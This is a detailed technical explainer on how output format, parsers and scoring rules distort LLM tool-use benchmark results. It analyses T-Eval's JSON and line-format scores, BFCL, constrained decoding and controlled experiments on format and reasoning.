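# JSON or plain text: how output format affects measured LLM agent performance in tool-use tests

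## How a tool call is written, parsed and scored

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent combines such a model with ordinary software that can run functions, called tools, such as a search, a calculation or a booking. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text that names the tool and gives its arguments. The software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. Developers compare models with tool-use tests, which pose requests that need a tool and score the model's calls.

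Each test must specify how the model writes a tool call. Many require JSON, a common data-exchange format of quoted keys and values that a program can parse strictly. Others use plain lines of text or code. With the same requests and tools, a model's scores in two of these formats can differ by tens of points. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with the format, so it doesn't establish whether the model can pick the right tool.

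### From the request to the score

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) describes tool use as a loop in which the model receives descriptions of the tools, writes a call, and receives the result. A simple task takes one pass, while in a longer one the model repeats the loop until it gives a final answer. A test also needs a parser, which extracts the call from the model's text, and a scorer, which compares the extracted call with a reference answer.

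*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023), a tool-use benchmark, includes a tool for finding a property to stay in, `AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place`. The tool's description gives its name, a sentence on its purpose and one required parameter, `place`, a string that holds the name of the destination. If a user wants a property in Berlin, the test program puts the description and the user's request into the prompt, and the model generates text. The parser then tries to extract a tool name and a set of arguments with their values from that text. If it cannot, this is a parse failure, and a strict test records a zero whatever the text contained. When parsing succeeds, the scorer checks that the model chose the right tool and set `place` to Berlin. Some tests also run the call and check what it returned or changed.

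A test's reference answer can be in a different format from the one the model has to write. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of tool calls. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test for another evaluation framework, reproduces one item in full. A user with a loaded die, which lands on six 60% of the time, asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The prompt describes a tool for binomial probabilities in JSON, and the reference answer is the Python call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model has to find the three numbers in the user's conversational question and assign each to the right parameter, without doing any arithmetic.

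### One call in four notations

As a JSON dictionary, the Berlin call looks like this:

```
{"name": "AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place",
 "args": {"place": "Berlin"}}
```

A standard JSON parser rejects the whole text if the model uses single quotation marks, leaves a comma after the last entry, forgets a closing brace or opens with a sentence such as "Here is the call". In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) gave 100 prompts to five models of under two billion parameters, twice each, and asked for a bare JSON object. Of the 1,000 replies, five were valid JSON from the first character to the last. The study's own parser stripped the Markdown marks that models put around code, extracted everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one, and parsed the result. With this parser, the best model got 79 of 100 calls right.

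In the line format the call needs no quotation marks or braces:

```
name: AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place
place: Berlin
```

A plain-text tool call has no brackets or quotation marks that must balance, and a parser can skip a line that fits no pattern. But the parser relies on labels and line breaks, so it can lose the call if the model writes "Tool:" instead of "name:" or if an address runs over two lines.

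ReAct, a prompting scheme from 2023, has the model alternate written reasoning with labelled actions:

```
Action: AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place
Action Input: {"place": "Berlin"}
```

In this format, the parser searches for two labels, `Action` and `Action Input`. It finds no usable call if the model stops after the `Action` line or writes "search for properties in Berlin" instead of the tool's name. The text after `Action Input` is often JSON, so it can contain any JSON error.

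The Python version is the shortest:

```
AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place(place="Berlin")
```

A tool call written in Python syntax is invalid if it has a missing bracket or a colon in place of the equals sign. Missing quotation marks are a less obvious error. `place=Berlin` is valid syntax, but it refers to a variable named Berlin, so a parser that accepts only literal values will reject it.

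### Native calls, prompt mode and constrained decoding

In native function calling, the developer sends tool descriptions through the model provider's interface. The provider parses the model's output and returns the call as structured data, separate from the model's prose. OpenAI's *function calling* guide defines a function as a tool described by a JSON schema, a formal list of permitted fields and types. It also describes custom tools, which take free text. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the same exchange, in which the developer passes a tool with an input schema and runs the call when a tool-use block comes back.

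In prompt mode, the benchmark describes the tools and the required format in the prompt text and parses the reply itself. Kutschka and Geiger ran all their tests this way because native interfaces return calls only as JSON, which makes it impossible to compare notations.

Either mode can put a model at a disadvantage. On *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tools, Claude-4-Sonnet scored 62.28 with native calls and 35.55 in prompt mode on the same tasks. The paper attributes the gap to a prompt template that differed from the one in the model's training; in prompt mode the model often invented the tool's response. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found the reverse on BFCL for two small Llama models, which were consistently more accurate in prompt mode. For each model, it reported the score from whichever mode was higher.

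Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the decoder blocks any token that would break the required syntax. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that does this and guarantees that arguments match the schema. The guarantee covers only form, so a call with `place` = Bern satisfies the schema even if the correct value is Berlin.

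### Three kinds of matching

Exact matching gives credit only if two pieces of text are identical. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching, alone or with other metrics. Exact matching suits a tool's name, which is either right or wrong, but if applied to a whole call, it would fail a model for an extra space.

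AST matching avoids that problem. An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the structure that a parser builds from code, in this case a function with named parameters and their values. The scorer compares the parts of the tree with the reference, so spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect the score. According to EvalScope's *bfcl v3* page, the check covers parameter names, types and structure. In the die example, a call that gives `p` before `n` is still correct, but one that gives `n` as the word "twenty" has the wrong type. Scorers differ in how strictly they compare values. Shahriar and Mastoi ignored capitalization and allowed numbers to differ by up to 0.1%.

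Matching by similarity of meaning is looser still. A second language model converts the answer and the reference into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so near-synonyms score close to 1. Chen and colleagues score arguments and plans this way, using Sentence-BERT. "Berlin, Germany" would then earn most of the credit, where exact matching gives none, but a wrong city may also earn some.

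### Splitting the score

Suppose a test has *N* items, the parser extracts a call from *P* of them, and *C* of those calls are correct. If every parse failure counts as wrong, the score is *C/N*, which equals *P/N* times *C/P*. In words:

**strict score = parse rate × conditional accuracy**

Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among the outputs that could be parsed. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) splits the scores of voice agents into two similar factors, except that the first also requires the agent to name the right tool. With clean transcripts, the paper's main agent named the right tool in 91.3% of the cases that needed one, and 89.5% of those calls had the right arguments, so it was correct in 81.7% of those cases overall.

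Now take two models on a test of 200 items. Both are right in 80% of the calls that the parser can read.

| | Parsed | Correct | Parse rate | Conditional accuracy | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 | 152 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Model B | 100 | 80 | 50% | 80% | 40% |

A leaderboard that prints only the last column shows a 36-point gap that comes entirely from parsing. Such gaps occur in practice. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that read images, reports that fixing how its pipeline generated and routed Gemini 3 Flash's outputs raised the parse rate from 0.208 to 0.993 and the mean score from 0.168 to 0.788. The mean score divided by the parse rate was about 0.81 before the fix and 0.79 after it, so the quality of the readable answers hardly changed.

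Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. In Shahriar and Mastoi's test, with each model always choosing its most likely next token, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 75 of 100 calls right and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B got 72. All 25 of the larger model's failures were replies that didn't parse, while the smaller model had 18 that didn't parse and 10 that parsed but were wrong.

Conditional accuracy covers only the outputs that parse, which are not a random sample of the test and may come from its easier items. It therefore can't reliably separate a model's skill from its formatting. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score of 100% excludes all 20 weather requests, because none of its replies to them could be parsed. Shahriar and Mastoi inspected those replies and attributed the failures to formatting rather than an inability to copy the values, but the score would be 100% in either case.

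Constrained decoding makes some of the malformed calls parseable, so their content can be scored. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls on BFCL by 15.5 percentage points but AST accuracy by only 5.5. If the constraint did not change the other calls, roughly one in three of the newly valid calls was correct. This low rate is consistent with malformed calls coming disproportionately from hard items, although the forced syntax may itself have made some answers wrong.

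One precaution is to report accuracy both ways. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, excludes invalid outputs from its main figures but also reports a second set that counts them as failures, because they may not be missing at random. The two figures are nearly the same when almost every output parses. For a model like B they are far apart, and the model's true accuracy could still fall outside them. B would have been right on anywhere from 40% to 90% of the test, depending on how many of its 100 unreadable outputs contained the right call. The equivalent range for A is 76% to 81%, which lies within B's, so these figures don't show which model is better at choosing tools.

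### What a format confound is

A format effect is a model's score in JSON minus its score in the other format on the same items. It becomes a format confound when someone mistakes it for a difference in the skill the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues write that benchmark items often include subtasks requiring abilities the benchmark wasn't designed to measure, and that these distort the result. Producing a required format is one of their examples, and 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed ask for JSON or another structured format in at least some items. They advise designers to test formatting separately and to allow retries.

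Whether an effect is a confound depends on what the test results are used to claim. A company whose software accepts only strict JSON has good reason to score a malformed call as a failure, because the call would fail in use, but that score is misleading as evidence that a model cannot plan.

A change of format can affect the score in three ways, which need different fixes. One is by changing what the model generates. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared two ways of getting JSON tool calls from small models, instructions in the prompt and a schema enforced during decoding. Every output was valid with both methods, but accuracy was 43.5 points lower with the enforced schema. Parse failures therefore cannot explain the drop, and a better parser would not fix it.

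A different parser can also change the score while the model's text stays the same. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a set of simple BFCL items with the parser recommended in the documentation for its model family, and the model scored 0.00. They then ran a different extraction program on the same 100 stored replies. It recovered 97 calls, 92 of which passed BFCL's official check.

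The last way format can affect a score is through the scorer's rule for granting credit. *The Format Tax* (2026) counts a correct answer whether or not it complies with the requested format, and under that rule its models averaged 57.3% on reasoning problems. Only 55.7% of their outputs were in valid format, so a rule that also required valid format would have given them at most 55.7%. Sometimes the rule changes along with the format. T-Eval requires an exact match in the JSON version of a task on details that it scores by meaning in the line version, so part of the gap between a model's two scores may come from the stricter marking.

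## A benchmark scored in both formats: T-Eval

T-Eval divides tool use into six abilities and tests five of them twice, once with replies in JSON and once with replies in plain lines. Chen and colleagues released it in December 2023 and presented it at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. They had noticed that a few models, especially small ones, often wrote replies that the test program could not parse, which distorted the scores. They therefore added an easy level in the line format, which they call "string", and kept JSON as the difficult level because products commonly use it. They tested 20 models at both levels.

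On one of the abilities T-Eval tests, a small model scored 68.7 when it answered in plain-text lines and 0.2 when it answered in JSON. But most of T-Eval's comparisons change something besides the format, so a gap like this can't be attributed to JSON alone.

### Queries, reference answers and abilities

The test uses 15 tools from areas such as travel, research and entertainment. GPT-3.5 wrote queries that each need two or three of them, and GPT-4 revised the queries. Three GPT-3.5 agents then produced the solutions: a planner chose the next step, an executor wrote and ran the call, and a reviewer reviewed the response. Human annotators checked 1,500 of these query-solution pairs and kept 553. (An appendix gives the number as 533, but the Plan test has 553 cases.) In one query, a researcher wants to find properties in Berlin and articles about solar energy, and look at up to three of each.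 The average solution takes 5.8 tool calls.

The stored solutions make it possible to test any step on its own. A model can answer a question about the fourth call without having made the first three, and the test doesn't depend on live services. Chen and colleagues drew 23,305 test cases from the solutions.

| Ability | Cases | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 2,660 | Write a call whose tool and values the prompt supplies | 0.5 for valid format, plus 0.5 × share of correct parameters |
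| Plan | 553 | List all the calls that a query needs | Overlap with the reference plan, in order |
| Reason | 6,426 | State the next thought | Similarity of meaning to the reference thought |
| Retrieve | 6,426 | Name the next tool | 1 if it is the reference tool, otherwise 0 |
| Understand | 6,753 | Give the arguments of the next call | Similarity of meaning to the reference arguments |
| Review | 487 | Judge a tool's response, choosing from five options | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |

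Review has only one format because the model answers with a single letter. Each of the other five abilities is scored as the average of its two formats. The overall score is the mean of the six ability scores, so the 553 Plan cases count as much as the 6,753 Understand cases.

### Scoring a call and a plan

In Instruct, the model only has to copy a tool name and some values into a template. A reply that fits the template but has one of its two parameters wrong scores 0.75, and a reply that doesn't fit scores zero.

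Under this rule, a model's score limits how many of its replies could have passed the format check. The pass rate equals the score if every passing reply had all its parameters right, and is twice the score if none had any right. A model that scores 30 must therefore have written between 30% and 60% of its replies in a valid format.

Plan has a longer procedure. The scorer first compares each action in the model's plan with each action in the reference plan:

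**similarity = 0.75 × similarity of tool names + 0.25 × similarity of arguments**

Both similarities come from Sentence-BERT, which converts text into vectors. The scorer pairs actions from the two plans if their similarity is above 0.7, using each action at most once. It then finds the longest sequence of pairs that are in the same order in both plans. If that sequence has *l* pairs, precision is *l* divided by the number of actions in the tested model's plan, and recall is *l* divided by the number in the reference. The plan score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

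If the reference plan has four actions and the model writes five, three of which match in the right order, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and the score is about 0.67. The missing action and the two surplus ones both lower the score.

The arguments hardly affect the score. An identical tool name contributes 0.75, which exceeds the 0.7 threshold, so a plan that searches for properties in Bern instead of Berlin would normally lose nothing. A wrong tool with a similar name can also earn credit. If Sentence-BERT rated the similarity of two names at 0.9, the names would contribute 0.675, and the pair would pass with an argument similarity slightly over 0.1.

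### Large gaps, in both directions

Chen and colleagues tested three commercial models and 17 open ones in the first ten days of December 2023. All 20 models are now several generations old. Each cell in this selection of their results gives the line score, then the JSON score.

| Model | Instruct | Understand | Plan | Retrieve | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 95.9 | 83.2 / 88.3 | 88.9 / 86.7 | 91.3 / 86.6 | 65.6 / 65.1 |
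| Qwen-72B | 27.8 / 98.3 | 84.5 / 66.1 | 85.1 / 73.4 | 76.8 / 65.0 | 63.5 / 55.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 66.7 / 0.0 | 45.7 / 13.1 | 48.7 / 65.1 | 42.7 / 6.6 | 42.4 / 10.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 8.0 / 51.7 | 80.5 / 31.5 | 69.5 / 52.1 | 84.5 / 26.9 | 56.6 / 27.1 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 68.0 / 78.0 | 80.1 / 39.2 | 65.6 / 39.0 | 73.7 / 28.5 | 51.3 / 31.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 / 63.6 | 79.8 / 18.1 | 77.2 / 64.9 | 92.6 / 11.0 | 63.0 / 15.3 |
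| Vicuna-7B | 65.3 / 30.8 | 66.8 / 54.2 | 13.4 / 47.8 | 12.4 / 32.6 | 47.6 / 49.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 68.7 / 0.2 | 36.8 / 12.1 | 47.0 / 9.1 | 30.3 / 3.5 | 37.1 / 7.1 |

GPT-4 scored nearly the same in both formats, with no gap larger than about five points. Many open models did far worse in JSON. LLaMA2-7B scored 0.2 on Instruct in JSON, which means that fewer than one in 200 of its replies passed the format check. Qwen-72B, the best open model overall, slightly beat GPT-4 on Understand with plain-text lines but scored 22 points below it in JSON.

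Some models scored higher in JSON than in plain text, although plain text was supposed to be the easy format. On Instruct, nine of the 17 open models did better in JSON. Qwen-72B scored 98.3 there in JSON and 27.8 in plain text, which means at least 44% of its plain-text replies failed the format check. Vicuna-7B's Plan score was 34.4 points higher in JSON.

### What changes along with the format

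In the line format, Reason, Retrieve and Understand are consecutive questions in one conversation. For the Berlin query, the model first gives its next thought. The reference thought, "Find properties in Berlin", is then inserted, and the model chooses which tool to call. For the last question, the correct tool is also inserted, and the model gives the value of `place`. A model that starts with the wrong thought is therefore given the right one before it chooses a tool, and the final question names the parameter to fill in.

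In JSON, the model gets none of this help. It has to write its thought, a tool and the arguments in a single dictionary, and the scorer takes all three scores from that reply. If the model starts by looking for articles, its thought, tool and arguments may all be marked wrong. A missing brace can also lose it all three scores.

GPT-3.5's results suggest that the help matters. The model had little trouble with JSON. It scored 99.1 on Instruct in that format and 86.6 on Plan in both formats, and its Reason score was five points higher in JSON than in lines. Yet it scored 86.2 on Retrieve in JSON and 98.3 in lines. Parse failures are an unlikely cause, since Reason and Retrieve share the same JSON reply. The gap probably arose because the line version supplied the right thought. GPT-3.5 had also written the reference solutions, so the thoughts it received were in its own style. This may be why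 it beat GPT-4 on Retrieve by seven points in lines.

A rough calculation for a weaker model, Qwen-7B, separates the two causes. Its Reason score was 56.4 in lines and 34.1 in JSON. If parse failures account for that whole drop, about 60% of its JSON replies were readable. Its Retrieve score in JSON was 35.3, which would be about 58% on the readable replies alone, still far below the 89.0 it got in lines. This calculation assumes that the readable replies are typical of the rest, which may be wrong, but it indicates that much of the Retrieve gap came from something other than syntax.

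Averages over the 17 open models fit this explanation. The table gives the mean format effect, calculated from the published results. A negative figure means lower scores in JSON.

| Ability | Mean format effect | What else differs in the JSON version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −3.9 | Little, since both versions ask for JSON arguments |
| Plan | −11.6 | The arguments need a second kind of quotation mark |
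| Reason | −20.3 | The reply must also contain a tool and arguments |
| Retrieve | −32.7 | The model doesn't receive the reference thought |
| Understand | −30.4 | The model doesn't receive the reference thought, tool or parameter name |

The effect is almost three times as large on Retrieve and Understand as on Plan, where the model does the same task in both formats and gets no hints in either. The average effect on Instruct is small, but individual models range from 95.1 points lower in JSON (CodeLLaMA-7B) to 70.5 points higher (Qwen-72B).

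It is unclear how much the stricter scoring in JSON contributes. Chen and colleagues mention exact matching in their main text, but their appendix gives only one scoring rule per ability, and the rule for Plan and Understand is based on similarity of meaning.

Plan comes closest to a comparison of format alone. The query and the scoring procedure stay the same, and the model writes either a JSON list of actions or one action per line. Even so, the JSON prompt adds a difficulty that ordinary JSON tool calls don't have. It asks for each action's arguments as a dictionary inside a string, with single quotation marks inside that dictionary and double ones everywhere else. An action in the Berlin plan would look like this:

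```
{"id": 0,
 "name": "AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place",
 "args": "{'place': 'Berlin'}"}
```

If a model uses double quotation marks throughout, it ends the string too early and a strict parser rejects the entire plan. Chen and colleagues print only the JSON prompt for Plan, so the two prompts may also differ in other ways.

### The line template that contains JSON

Instruct has the biggest gaps, and its line version is not free of JSON. The example prompt that Chen and colleagues give in the benchmark's code repository asks for three labelled entries, `goal`, `name` and `args`, and describes the last as "JSON format api args in ONLY one line". A correct reply would be:

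```
goal: find a place to stay in Berlin
name: AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place
args: {"place": "Berlin"}
```

Instruct thus compares a call written entirely in JSON with a JSON dictionary inside a labelled template. Even if all of LLaMA2-7B's line replies passed the format check, it must have got at least 37% of the parameters right to score 68.7. If the parser enforced the template, the model must often have written a usable JSON dictionary for the arguments, although it almost never produced an acceptable JSON call. In that case, its problem was with the outer structure of the reply, not with braces and quotation marks in general.

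The template may also explain why Qwen-72B failed so often in the line format. In the paper, curly brackets surround the three entries, so the template looks like a JSON object without quotation marks. (The repository's version, published alongside data that the team revised in February 2024, has no brackets.) A model that tends strongly to write JSON might add the quotation marks, and a parser looking for plain labels could then reject a reply containing the right call. All three Qwen models fit this pattern, with JSON scores from 94.2 to 98.3 and line scores from 27.8 to 49.7. Chen and colleagues credit Qwen's strength in JSON to its training on format-specific instructions. They don't analyse the failed line replies, so it is only a guess that the same training lowered its line scores.

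Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) reran T-Eval and other tool-use benchmarks on newer models in *ToLeaP*. They report that T-Eval's template for LLaMA2 misspelled the marker that closes the user's turn, which garbled the prompt. If the published runs used this template, LLaMA2's scores are unreliable in both formats, and the error could have lowered the score in one format more than in the other.

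### Ranking the models by one format

T-Eval doesn't publish separate overall scores for each format, but its table has the scores needed to calculate them. The line total and the JSON total are each the mean of that format's five scores and Review. The average of the two totals matches the published overall score for all 20 models, apart from rounding. Ranks are among the 17 open models.

| Model | Line total | JSON total | Published overall |
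|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.6 (1st) | 39.4 (12th) | 56.0 (5th) |
| Qwen-72B | 69.7 (2nd) | 73.1 (1st) | 71.4 (1st) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 66.7 (4th) | 46.2 (4th) | 56.5 (4th) |
| LLaMA2-70B | 63.2 (6th) | 42.7 (10th) | 53.0 (6th) |
| AgentLM-7B | 60.9 (7th) | 21.9 (15th) | 41.4 (14th) |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.0 (14th) | 45.6 (6th) | 44.8 (12th) |

A developer who looked only at the line scores would have chosen Mistral-7B over Qwen-72B, a model ten times its size, even though Qwen-72B led by almost 34 points in JSON.

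That reversal depends on a single score, Qwen-72B's 27.8 on Instruct in lines. Without Instruct, Qwen-72B leads Mistral-7B in both formats, 78.0 to 75.2 in lines and 68.0 to 34.5 in JSON. On Plan, the cleanest comparison in the benchmark, its lead is almost the same in lines (7.9 points) and in JSON (8.5), which gives no sign that format changes which of the two models is better.

Other reversals are more robust. AgentLM-7B beat Vicuna-7B on Plan by 39.7 points in lines and lost to it by 31.9 in JSON. Their order also flips in the total scores, whether or not Instruct is included. Both models are based on LLaMA2-7B, but AgentLM was later trained on records of agents at work and Vicuna on conversations that users had shared. The Plan scores alone don't show which kind of training made the better planner.

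### Does skill in JSON carry over between tasks?

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model that can write JSON in one task may be unable to in another, so developers should train the format and the task together. Their examples are ChatGLM3-6B and Baichuan2-7B, which scored 80.8 and 78.0 on Instruct in JSON but did much worse on Plan and Reason in JSON than in plain text.

ChatGLM3-6B is a weak example, because its Plan score was only 8.4 points lower in JSON. Its Reason score halved, from 48.2 to 24.1, but the JSON version of that test also requires a tool and its arguments. Baichuan2-7B scored 26.6 points lower on Plan in JSON, and that gap needs another explanation.

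Plans may score lower in JSON because they contain more of it. An Instruct reply holds one call, while the average solution has about six. Suppose Baichuan2-7B formatted 92% of individual actions correctly, and a single error made the whole plan unreadable. About 61% of its six-action plans would then parse (0.92 to the sixth power), which would lower its line score of 65.6 to about 40. It actually scored 39.0. Its Instruct score is compatible with any pass rate from 78% to 100%, so the same accuracy on each action could account for the whole drop.

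LLaMA2-13B is better evidence for the authors' conclusion, although they don't use it. It scored 0.0 on Instruct in JSON, where it only had to copy values into a template, and 65.1 on Plan in JSON, where it had to work out the steps and handle two kinds of quotation marks. CodeLLaMA-7B similarly scored 0.9 and 44.3. Both models could evidently write JSON that the parser accepted, so their low Instruct scores must have come from something about the JSON version of that task, perhaps its wording or the way replies were parsed. These results confirm that JSON scores on one task are a poor guide to JSON scores on another, and they make it doubtful that Instruct measures a general ability to write JSON.

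The advice on training goes further than the evidence. The study compared existing models and trained none, so it could not test whether learning a format and a task together works better than learning them separately.

### Does the line format reveal underlying ability?

Chen and colleagues call the second format "inclusive" evaluation. A strict test gives weak models a low score without showing why, so a model that can plan but can't write JSON looks the same as one that can do neither. The line format is meant to distinguish the two.

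Their example is Baichuan2-13B. They write that its poor JSON led to a low Plan score, but that it scored 65.6 in lines, 25 points higher. Those numbers don't match their table, which gives the 13B model Plan scores of 69.5 in lines and 52.1 in JSON, a gap of 17.4. The 65.6 belongs to Baichuan2-7B, whose gap is 26.6. But Baichuan2-7B doesn't quite fit the example either, because it scored 78.0 on Instruct in JSON, so its JSON wasn't poor. Baichuan2-13B scored 51.7 on Instruct in JSON and only 8.0 in lines.

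AgentLM-7B would have been a better choice. It scored 13.1 on Instruct in JSON, and its Plan score was 53.1 in lines but only 15.9 in JSON. Matching the reference plans this well requires some ability to plan, so the low JSON score was misleading. The authors are right in this sense, and 13 of the 17 open models had a higher Plan score in lines than in JSON.

The other four models scored higher in JSON. Vicuna-7B scored 47.8 in JSON but 13.4 in lines, which on its own would have made it look unable to plan. The gain in JSON was 16.4 points for LLaMA2-13B, 28.2 for Vicuna-13B and 5.1 for LLaMA2-70B. A good Plan score in either format is therefore evidence of ability, but a bad score in one format is only weak evidence that a model lacks it. The higher of the two scores is a better guide to what a model can do than their average, which T-Eval uses for its ranking.

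Chen and colleagues also write that JSON scores don't separate models that are bad at the format. This is partly true for Instruct, where LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and CodeLLaMA-7B all scored below 1. But across the 17 open models, JSON totals run from 11.8 to 73.1, about twice the range of the line totals (42.5 to 72.6). Part of the JSON spread comes from differences in how often the models' replies parse.

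A line score can also be too high. Line scores on Reason ranged from 28.7 to 65.6, so even the lowest-scoring model was far from zero, though GPT-4 was also far from 100. Sentence-BERT scoring gives partial credit to almost any sentence on the right subject, while an unreadable JSON reply gets nothing. Part of the difference between the formats therefore comes from how bad answers are scored.

As an outside check, Chen and colleagues had several models solve whole tasks and asked GPT-4 to compare their responses with GPT-3.5's. The models' win rates followed roughly the same trend as their T-Eval scores. Those scores average the two formats, so the check can't show which format measures the models' ability more accurately.

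### Newer models on the same test

*Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) still used T-Eval as its main test and described it as the largest available benchmark of tool use. The 2025 reruns by Chen, Song and colleagues include many models released after the original study, again in both formats.

In those reruns, JSON was often the better format for planning. Llama-3.3-70B scored 69.5 on Plan in lines and 86.4 in JSON, Qwen2.5-14B 68.6 and 83.1, and Qwen2.5-32B 68.9 and 81.4. On Instruct, all three were above 97 in both formats. If the line format were the better measure of underlying ability, these models would be worse planners than Mistral-7B was in 2023, which is hard to believe. Llama-3.1-8B went the other way, with 81.5 in lines and 60.3 in JSON, so the advantage of JSON was not universal. (The table's rows for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o add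 nothing new, because they repeat T-Eval's original figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

Several models trained to reason at length before answering did badly in both formats. QwQ-32B scored 86.9 on Instruct in lines and 29.7 in JSON, and 45.9 and 22.2 on Plan. On Understand it scored 29.0 in JSON and zero in lines. Four other reasoning models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also scored zero on Understand in lines. It is implausible that models of this size never supplied a relevant argument. More probably, the scoring program was built to read a short answer and received pages of reasoning, or the model reached its length limit before it answered. Either way, the line format was added to T-Eval to keep parse failures from lowering scores, but for these models its scores were no more believable than the JSON scores.

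Output format still affects the scores of some current models. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test in which a model uses tools while talking to a simulated customer, includes an experiment that removes the instruction to write output in JSON. On the telecom tasks, Kimi-K3's score rose by 17.8 points to 84.8 without the instruction. The other nine models' scores changed by 6.4 points or less, some up and some down. Unlike most of T-Eval's comparisons, this one changes a single instruction and keeps the task the same.

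## Controlled experiments on format and reasoning, without tools

Math problems need no tools, and their answers are the same in prose or JSON, so researchers can give a model the same problem twice and change only the output format. T-Eval rarely did this. In these experiments, JSON has lowered scores by anywhere from zero to more than 60 percentage points. The loss depends on the model, how much the JSON has to contain, and whether the model can reason before it answers.

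### Four possible causes

By blocking some tokens, constrained decoding changes the probabilities of those that remain. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *V* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the decoder uses:

**q(t) = p(t) / V if the syntax permits t, and 0 if it does not**

The decoder applies this rule one token at a time without looking ahead. Suppose a JSON field accepts only whole numbers. The model begins its answer with 3 (probability 0.6) or 4 (probability 0.4). After a 3, it would usually continue to 3.5 and would stop with probability 0.1. After a 4, it would stop with probability 0.9.

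| Answer | First digit | Stops there | Both steps | Share of whole-number answers | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

Without the constraint, the model is six times as likely to write a plain 4 as a plain 3. The constraint allows both first digits, so the odds at the first step stay at 60 to 40 in favor of 3. At the second step, the decoder blocks the decimal point and the model has to stop, so 3 becomes the more common answer.

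Özgü, Wu and colleagues give a more extreme case in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026). The output must be five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. A model that picks digits at random should produce each of the 17 valid strings equally often, but under masking it writes 00000 half the time. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that step-by-step masking doesn't, in general, sample from the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. The proof doesn't establish how often the mismatch turns a right answer into a wrong one.

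A second possible cause is the order of the fields. A model writes from left to right, so if the answer comes first, or if there is no field for reasoning, it has to answer before working through the problem. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o got 56.3% right in free text and 58.7% in JSON with a reasoning field followed by an answer field, but only 17.0% when the JSON had just an answer field. The three other models lost at most about five points from the same change, possibly because they wrote their reasoning outside the JSON.

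Syntax also takes up tokens, and *ToolScan* (2024) suggests that this leaves a smaller share of the output for the task. Long replies can reach the output limit before they get to the answer. But JSON doesn't always make replies longer. *The Format Tax* compared about 110,000 pairs of replies and found that the structured reply was shorter than its free-text counterpart in 71% of them, with a median difference of 162 tokens.

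Finally, asking for a format may itself change what the model writes. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". When the prompt asked for a structured format, the models' answers became more conventional. Average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The effect was uneven, and only six of the 44 models individually showed a statistically significant change.

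### The 2024 study and the reply to it

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with several ways of getting structured output, including JSON mode (a setting in the provider's interface) and an instruction to follow a schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. They tested five models with nine variations of each prompt. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of several words) and Shuffled Objects (tracking who holds what after a series of swaps).

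Asking for JSON without specifying a schema lowered GSM8K scores only a little for three of the four models compared, but specifying the schema often lowered them a lot. The last column gives the share of JSON replies that didn't parse.

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON, with schema | Parse failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1% |
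| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parse failures are not the main reason for the losses. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result supports this, since it lost 27 points with almost no failures, but Claude 3 Haiku's does not. If Haiku's failures occurred in the runs with a schema and were counted as wrong answers, they would account for 52 of the 63 points it lost, lowering its score to about 35 even if the readable replies had been as accurate as free text.

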